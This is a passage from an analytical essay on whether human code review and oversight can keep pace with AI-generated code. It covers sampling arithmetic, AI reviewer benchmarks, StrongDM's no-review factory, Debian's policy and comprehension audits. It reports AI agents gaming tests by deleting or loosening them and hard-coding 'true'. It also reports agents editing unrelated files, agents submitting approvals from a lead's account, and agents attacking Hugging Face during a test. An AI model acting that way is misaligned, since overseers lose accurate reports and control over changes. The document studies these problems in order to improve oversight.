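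Few people could review for 40 hours a week, since they also have to design, plan and fix things, and their attention fades. So far, reviewers have not shifted their time to review on a large scale. Written comments per person stayed roughly level while code per person more than doubled. The first premise therefore describes the past two years fairly well, but it is weaker as a prediction, because managers can change both the output and the review hours.

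### Checks that replace reading

A person does not have to read everything a machine has checked. Type checks reject code that passes the wrong kind of data to a function, and automated tests compare a program's results with the expected ones. A machine-checked proof can cover every possible input. Jarred Sumner merged a million-line port of Bun without reading all of it because more than a million existing checks had passed.

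Someone still has to confirm that the team tested or proved the right thing. Suppose an agent proves that its sorting function always returns a list in order. A function that always returns an empty list would also satisfy this, since an empty list is never out of order. The statement must also say that the result contains the same items as the input. Checking these two conditions takes far less time than reading the program, but a person who skips them has checked very little. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution had a similar problem, because its Lean version did not match the written paper.

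Tests are also less reliable when an agent can change them. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software-security guidance, lists several ways agents get failing tests to pass without fixing the code: they delete the test, loosen its condition, replace the part under test with a stand-in, or write a test that expects the faulty behavior. OWASP concludes that tests written by the same agent as the code give no independent assurance. It recommends that people review every change an agent makes to a test and write the tests for security-critical code by hand. Reviewers then read tests in place of some of the code, which saves time only if the tests are shorter or easier to understand than the code.

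Agents can also slow review by editing files unrelated to the task. Reviewers who focus on the requested change miss these edits. OWASP calls this the most common review failure in agentic coding but gives no figures. It advises reviewing every file individually, which takes longer.

AI can explain or pre-screen a change for the reviewer, but the evidence that this saves time is weak. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews worked no faster. It also cites a study of 4,335 pull requests at a company, where developers acted on many automated comments but pull requests took longer to close. In Newman and colleagues' survey, AI users did not find it easier to keep up.

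### Who decides which changes are routine

The load ratio counts every line equally, but some new code is formatting or a script for a single experiment, and some never reaches users. In the study by Demirer and colleagues, releases grew far less than lines of code. If most of the unread code is like this, the ratio exaggerates the problem.

However, somebody has to sort the harmless changes from the others, and a small or tidy change can still contain a fault. Liu and colleagues give an example from librealsense, an Intel project. GitHub Copilot replaced a number in the code with a named constant, normally a harmless clean-up, but never defined the constant. The program failed with an error when it reached that line, and a maintainer fixed it more than three weeks later. In another project, one line by Copilot could have let an attacker run commands on the machine. Depending on the assistant,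 between 7.5% and 14.8% of commits with an AI label introduced at least one problem that automated checkers could find. Most of these problems only make code harder to maintain, but a commit's size or description doesn't show whether it contains a more serious one.

If the agent that wrote a change also labels it routine, the label is unreviewed output too. A team can instead require human review based on which files a change touches. OWASP recommends naming required reviewers for sensitive files, such as deployment scripts and the settings that control automated builds. These files can look unimportant, but they run automatically, often with high privileges. People set the rule once and it applies to any number of changes, although it doesn't cover dangerous edits to ordinary files.

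Code that a company never releases can matter too. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a flaw in an AI company's research code can end up in a trained model, where it may be impossible to detect and removing it requires retraining. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so harm can occur even when customers receive nothing.

### What a random sample can show

A team that can't read everything can read a random sample. Suppose it draws 300 of its merged changes at random, reviews them carefully and finds no defects. The chance of such a result depends on how common defects are:

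**Chance of a clean sample** = (1 − defect rate)^(changes in the sample)

If a team reviews 300 randomly chosen changes and finds no defects, it can be 95% confident that its defect rate is below about 1%, because the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, if 1% of all changes were defective. The total number of changes does not appear in the formula, so 300 reviews give the same assurance about ten thousand changes as about ten million. A team that only needs to know its defect rate does not have to increase its review hours as its output grows.

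A low defect rate can still mean many defects, since one percent of a million changes is 10,000. To rule out lower rates, the team needs a larger sample, with a size of roughly three divided by the rate. The table assumes 288 lines per change, the average at He and colleagues' company in April 2026, and a careful review speed of 200 to 400 lines an hour.

| Defect rate that a clean sample rules out | Changes to review | Hours of review | Defects in a million changes at that rate |
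|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 216–432 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 2,160–4,320 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 21,600–43,200 | 100 |

The last row also shows how much review it takes to find a rare fault. If one change in 10,000 has the fault, a team must review about 30,000 changes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, which would take one person 11 to 22 years of full-time work. A fault that could expose customers' data may well be this rare, and sampling gives it the same weight as a misspelled label on a button.

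Reviewers also miss defects. If they caught 68% of them, as peer inspection did at one organization, a sample of 300 with no defects found would put the true rate below about 1.5%, rather than the 1% that would apply if they caught everything. If they caught only 14%, as developers there did when they checked their own code, the limit would be about 7%.

Sampling works better when people know where the serious faults are likely to be. If all the 1-in-10,000 faults were in the tenth of changes that touch logins, payments or build scripts, one in 1,000 of those changes would be faulty, and 3,000 reviews would be enough. But this again depends on sorting the changes correctly, because faults outside the chosen tenth would never be sampled.

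### How much AI reviewers catch

AI review is the main candidate to replace human reading. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can merge. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that this review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service.

All of those bugs had got past the checks the company used at the time, so adding the AI reviewer would have helped. But the other two thirds would still have reached users. The figure leaves out bugs that engineers caught and Claude might have missed, so it can't show what would happen if Claude replaced the engineers. Anthropic also gives no rate of false alarms, and a reviewer that flags nearly everything would catch many bugs.

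Independent tests give similar or lower results. On *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a set of 584 changes with known defects, the best AI reviewers caught about one third of the defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist made useful comments 78.0% of the time but caught only 8.1% of the defects, so a team that judged it by its comments would overrate it. The paper recommends that AI reviewers assist people rather than decide what merges.

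Two other tests used human reviewers' comments as the standard. Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, had eight leading models review 350 pull requests, and they found between 15% and 31% of the issues people had raised. All eight did worse when given more of the surrounding code. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT raised only 10% of the improvements human reviewers had suggested on 179 pull requests. It also raised many issues the reviewers had not, and about 40% of these were meaningful.

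Tests of this kind give people a perfect score by design, because they count only issues that a person raised. They also include comments on style and small improvements, so a model could do badly on them and still find serious bugs. *CR-Bench-v2* avoids both problems, but it relied on Claude models to select the cases, write the reference answers and judge the results. Two of the review systems it tested could not run code, which a coding agent normally can. At least one used GPT-5.2, although OpenAI had newer models by then. Current AI reviewers may therefore catch more than a third of defects, but the published evidence doesn't show that they catch nearly all.

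### Errors that the writer and the checker share

Adding AI reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If each one catches a third of defects and they fail independently, two together miss 44% and ten miss less than 2%. Ten reviewers with identical blind spots miss 67%, the same as one. Real reviewers fall somewhere in between, and a single reviewer's catch rate does not show how much their blind spots overlap.

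The same problem arises when one AI writes code and another checks it. If a model misinterprets what a function should do, another copy of it may make the same mistake and approve the result. Anthropic's retrospective provides little evidence about this problem because it tested Claude on bugs in code that the company credits to its engineers, while Claude now writes most of the company's code.

A company can measure shared blind spots by planting faults, much as sabotage tests measure a monitor's detection rate. This takes less work than waiting for rare faults to turn up in a sample, but the planted faults have to resemble the ones the writing model makes, and nobody can plant a fault they haven't thought of.

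People and AI reviewers seem to overlap less. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) found that AI reviews often focus on different aspects of the code than human reviews, which suggests that the two work better together. If a person misses 32% of defects and an AI reviewer independently misses two thirds, about 21% get past both. The controlled study with expert developers suggests that the real gain is smaller. AI reviews redirected the developers' attention, and the developers found more minor problems but no additional serious ones. Reading the AI's comments first may make a person's review less independent.

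Review also has benefits that bug counts don't measure, such as spreading knowledge through the team. Half of the developers who answered Newman and colleagues' question about this said review had become less valuable for learning new coding approaches, while 28% disagreed. Better AI reviewers would not restore review's value for learning.

### From less reading to less oversight

Whether a gap in reading means a loss of oversight depends on how oversight is defined. If it is the share of changes that a person reviews, most of the evidence suggests it has fallen. Review coverage fell at He and colleagues' company and across open-source AI projects in 2026, although reversals at the company stayed steady.

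Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite for agent-written pull requests in their sample of GitHub projects. More than half of those merged in mid-2025 had no human review, but by early 2026 the share had fallen toward 14%, about the same as for human-written ones. Early users may have merged agents' work unchecked and then learned to review it as they would a person's. The sample ends before the second quarter of 2026, when review coverage in open-source AI projects was at its lowest.

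Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1% of agent-written pull requests had no independent reviewer, because only the developer who had launched the agent examined them, compared with 21.5% of human-written ones that lacked an independent reviewer. They also warn that their trends change direction under different but equally defensible methods. They cite a study of individual reviewers in which approvals rose and comments became rarer over time, and conclude that researchers disagree on whether human oversight is eroding.

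Even a falling share might not matter if people kept control in some other way. Managers routinely approve work they have not read. They can do so because somebody below them understands it, can answer questions about it and bears responsibility if it fails. When an agent writes a change and another agent reviews it, there may be no such person. On this view, oversight depends on whether somebody understands the work, and the number of lines people read is only indirect evidence of that.

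There are some signs that people at AI companies understand less of their work than they used to. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code anymore, and a colleague known online as roon, who says the team has to use one copy of GPT-6 Astra to read the output of another. An Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are individual accounts, and Bodkin and colleagues chose them to support their proposal.

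Experiments offer firmer evidence that relying on AI can weaken the skills that review needs. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized trials by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI were worse afterward at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding bugs, and on average were not significantly faster. If this also happens over years of ordinary work, each hour of review will be less effective, and the load ratio will understate the problem.

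### No human review

The software company StrongDM has removed people from code review. Its chief technology officer, McCarthy (2026), says in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that humans must not write the code either. He also suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day on tokens per engineer has room for improvement.

McCarthy acknowledges that ordinary tests were not enough. The agents took shortcuts, such as writing code that always returned "true" to pass a narrow test. The team therefore wrote scenarios, descriptions of what a user wants to do from start to finish, and often stored them outside the codebase. An agent cannot easily fit its code to a scenario it hasn't seen, or rewrite the scenario to fit the code. An AI model judges the results, and the team measures "satisfaction", the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user. The team also built working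 imitations of the services its software depends on, including Slack, Jira and Google Docs, so that it could run scenarios safely and in large numbers.

The method partly addresses the sampling problem. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour. At 3,000 an hour, it would take ten hours to run the 30,000 trials needed for a 1-in-10,000 fault. But those trials reveal only faults that a scenario triggers and the AI judge recognizes. Someone also has to decide whether the scenarios describe the right behavior. McCarthy reports no defect or incident rates, so how well the method works is unknown.

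Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) raises a different objection, which is that the rules at StrongDM, a security software company, overturn the usual way of assigning responsibility for what software does, and existing regulation is not prepared for this. In StrongDM's favor, its policy is explicit, so customers can know that nobody reads the code and ask what replaced human review. A record full of approvals without comments, by contrast, can suggest scrutiny that did not take place.

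### Human review of every change

OWASP takes the opposite position, that every AI-assisted change should have a human owner responsible for its security and maintenance, and that a developer should explicitly approve it before it merges. Approval means the developer has reviewed and understood the change, and an AI system's approval is not a substitute.

Newman and colleagues cite Debian, a volunteer project that maintains a widely used free operating system, as another organization that requires human review of all pull requests. The policy Debian adopted is less strict. According to Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), its developers voted on eight proposals in August 2026. A ban on AI-assisted contributions needed three times as many votes as "none of the above" and lost to it by 144 to 257. The winning proposal beat "none of the above" by 281 to 126. Under it, contributors are expected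 to understand, review and test AI output before they submit it and are encouraged to disclose AI use, but it does not call for a second reviewer.

Supporters of the ban wrote that AI-generated submissions from newcomers strain reviewers, and that newcomers who depend on AI do not learn enough to replace the experienced developers who burn out. If they are right, AI adds to reviewers' work while reducing the supply of future reviewers. The winning text asks contributors to review their own work, which should help current reviewers, but it includes no way to check whether contributors do so.

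Requiring review also doesn't give people more time to do it. At Bashi AI, every merged change had the required approval, but agents had submitted some of those approvals from the technical lead's account. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* notes that Debian "added no new gate" and left contributors to apply the existing one. It cites an analysis in which the security company OX Security examined more than 300 code repositories and found AI-written code no worse per line than human code. The problem was its volume, because reading, running and discussing the code are the first steps teams drop.

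Mandatory review works best where the volume is small enough to review carefully or the team is willing to let the queue grow. Otherwise, the rule can lead people to do shallow reviews instead of skipping them, and shallow reviews are harder to detect.

### Holding back the input

In *The Final Bottleneck*, the programmer Armin Ronacher argues for slowing the arrival of work or turning some away. As in any queue, if work arrives faster than people can review it, the backlog grows until the system stops working. OpenClaw, an open-source project, had more than 2,500 pull requests open when he wrote. Many such changes go out of date before anyone can merge them, and by then their contributors may have lost interest. Another project, Pi, automatically closes pull requests from contributors who are not already trusted and sometimes stops accepting work for a while.

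This is the only one of the four positions that directly limits the growth of output. It keeps the old standard of review and requires no new technology, but some good work goes unread, especially from newcomers. A company that holds back its engineers also gives up some of the speed it paid for. Anthropic makes a related point about AI development as a whole, that a slowdown by one laboratory could let less cautious ones catch up.

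Ronacher has doubts about his own position. He expects that if code keeps arriving faster, AI will review it too, and people will approve the results each morning as a formality. He believes machines cannot be held accountable, so people must be able to understand the code they ship, but he says he does not know how the industry will ensure this.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues designed their audits for the companies that build the most advanced AI models. In each audit, independent auditors question a team about one contribution, which is a unit of work with one purpose, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. A contribution may consist of hundreds of pull requests, so the number of audits does not have to rise with the number of lines of code.

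The auditors choose a contribution, sometimes at random and sometimes because it received little human review. They study it and tell the team only shortly before the meeting, so that nobody has time to cram. The contributors must thoroughly understand the design, the code's behavior, the reasons for their decisions and the results. They do not have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, since often nobody in the field can.

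The team can pass, pass on condition that it fixes a gap, or fail. After a failure, the company must pause all releases, including internal ones, of systems that depend on the contribution until the team has repaired its understanding. Repeated failures can force the company to withdraw earlier releases. Teams can appeal to a review board, and the company may not punish individuals for a poor result. Bodkin and colleagues hope that the prospect of an audit will also make people check more carefully. They cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and relied less on automation.

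The number of audits needed follows from the arithmetic of random sampling. If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits, and by the same formula a 1% failure rate would take 459. A fairly small number of audits can therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding, but is unlikely to find a single team that has lost track of its work.

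Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of 22 audits over about three months. They estimate it would take roughly 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or 45 hours per audit, and 150 hours of company staff time, not counting training the auditors and giving them access. That is a small amount of work for a large AI company. It would be harder to find auditors who are expert enough to ask good questions and independent enough to report bad answers. Few organizations qualify, and most of those depend on AI companies for access. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised access to outside evaluators, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand.

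The pilot could show whether audits are practical and whether two auditors give the same grade, but not whether audits work. If the auditors found no gaps, either the staff understood their work or the audit was too weak to expose what they did not understand. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot could not distinguish these explanations. Auditing some people who had deliberately not read the work would help, but the planned measures do not include this.

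Even a reliable audit would leave some faults in place. The audit tests whether people understand their work, and errors of scientific judgment do not count as failures, so a team could explain a flawed design perfectly and pass.
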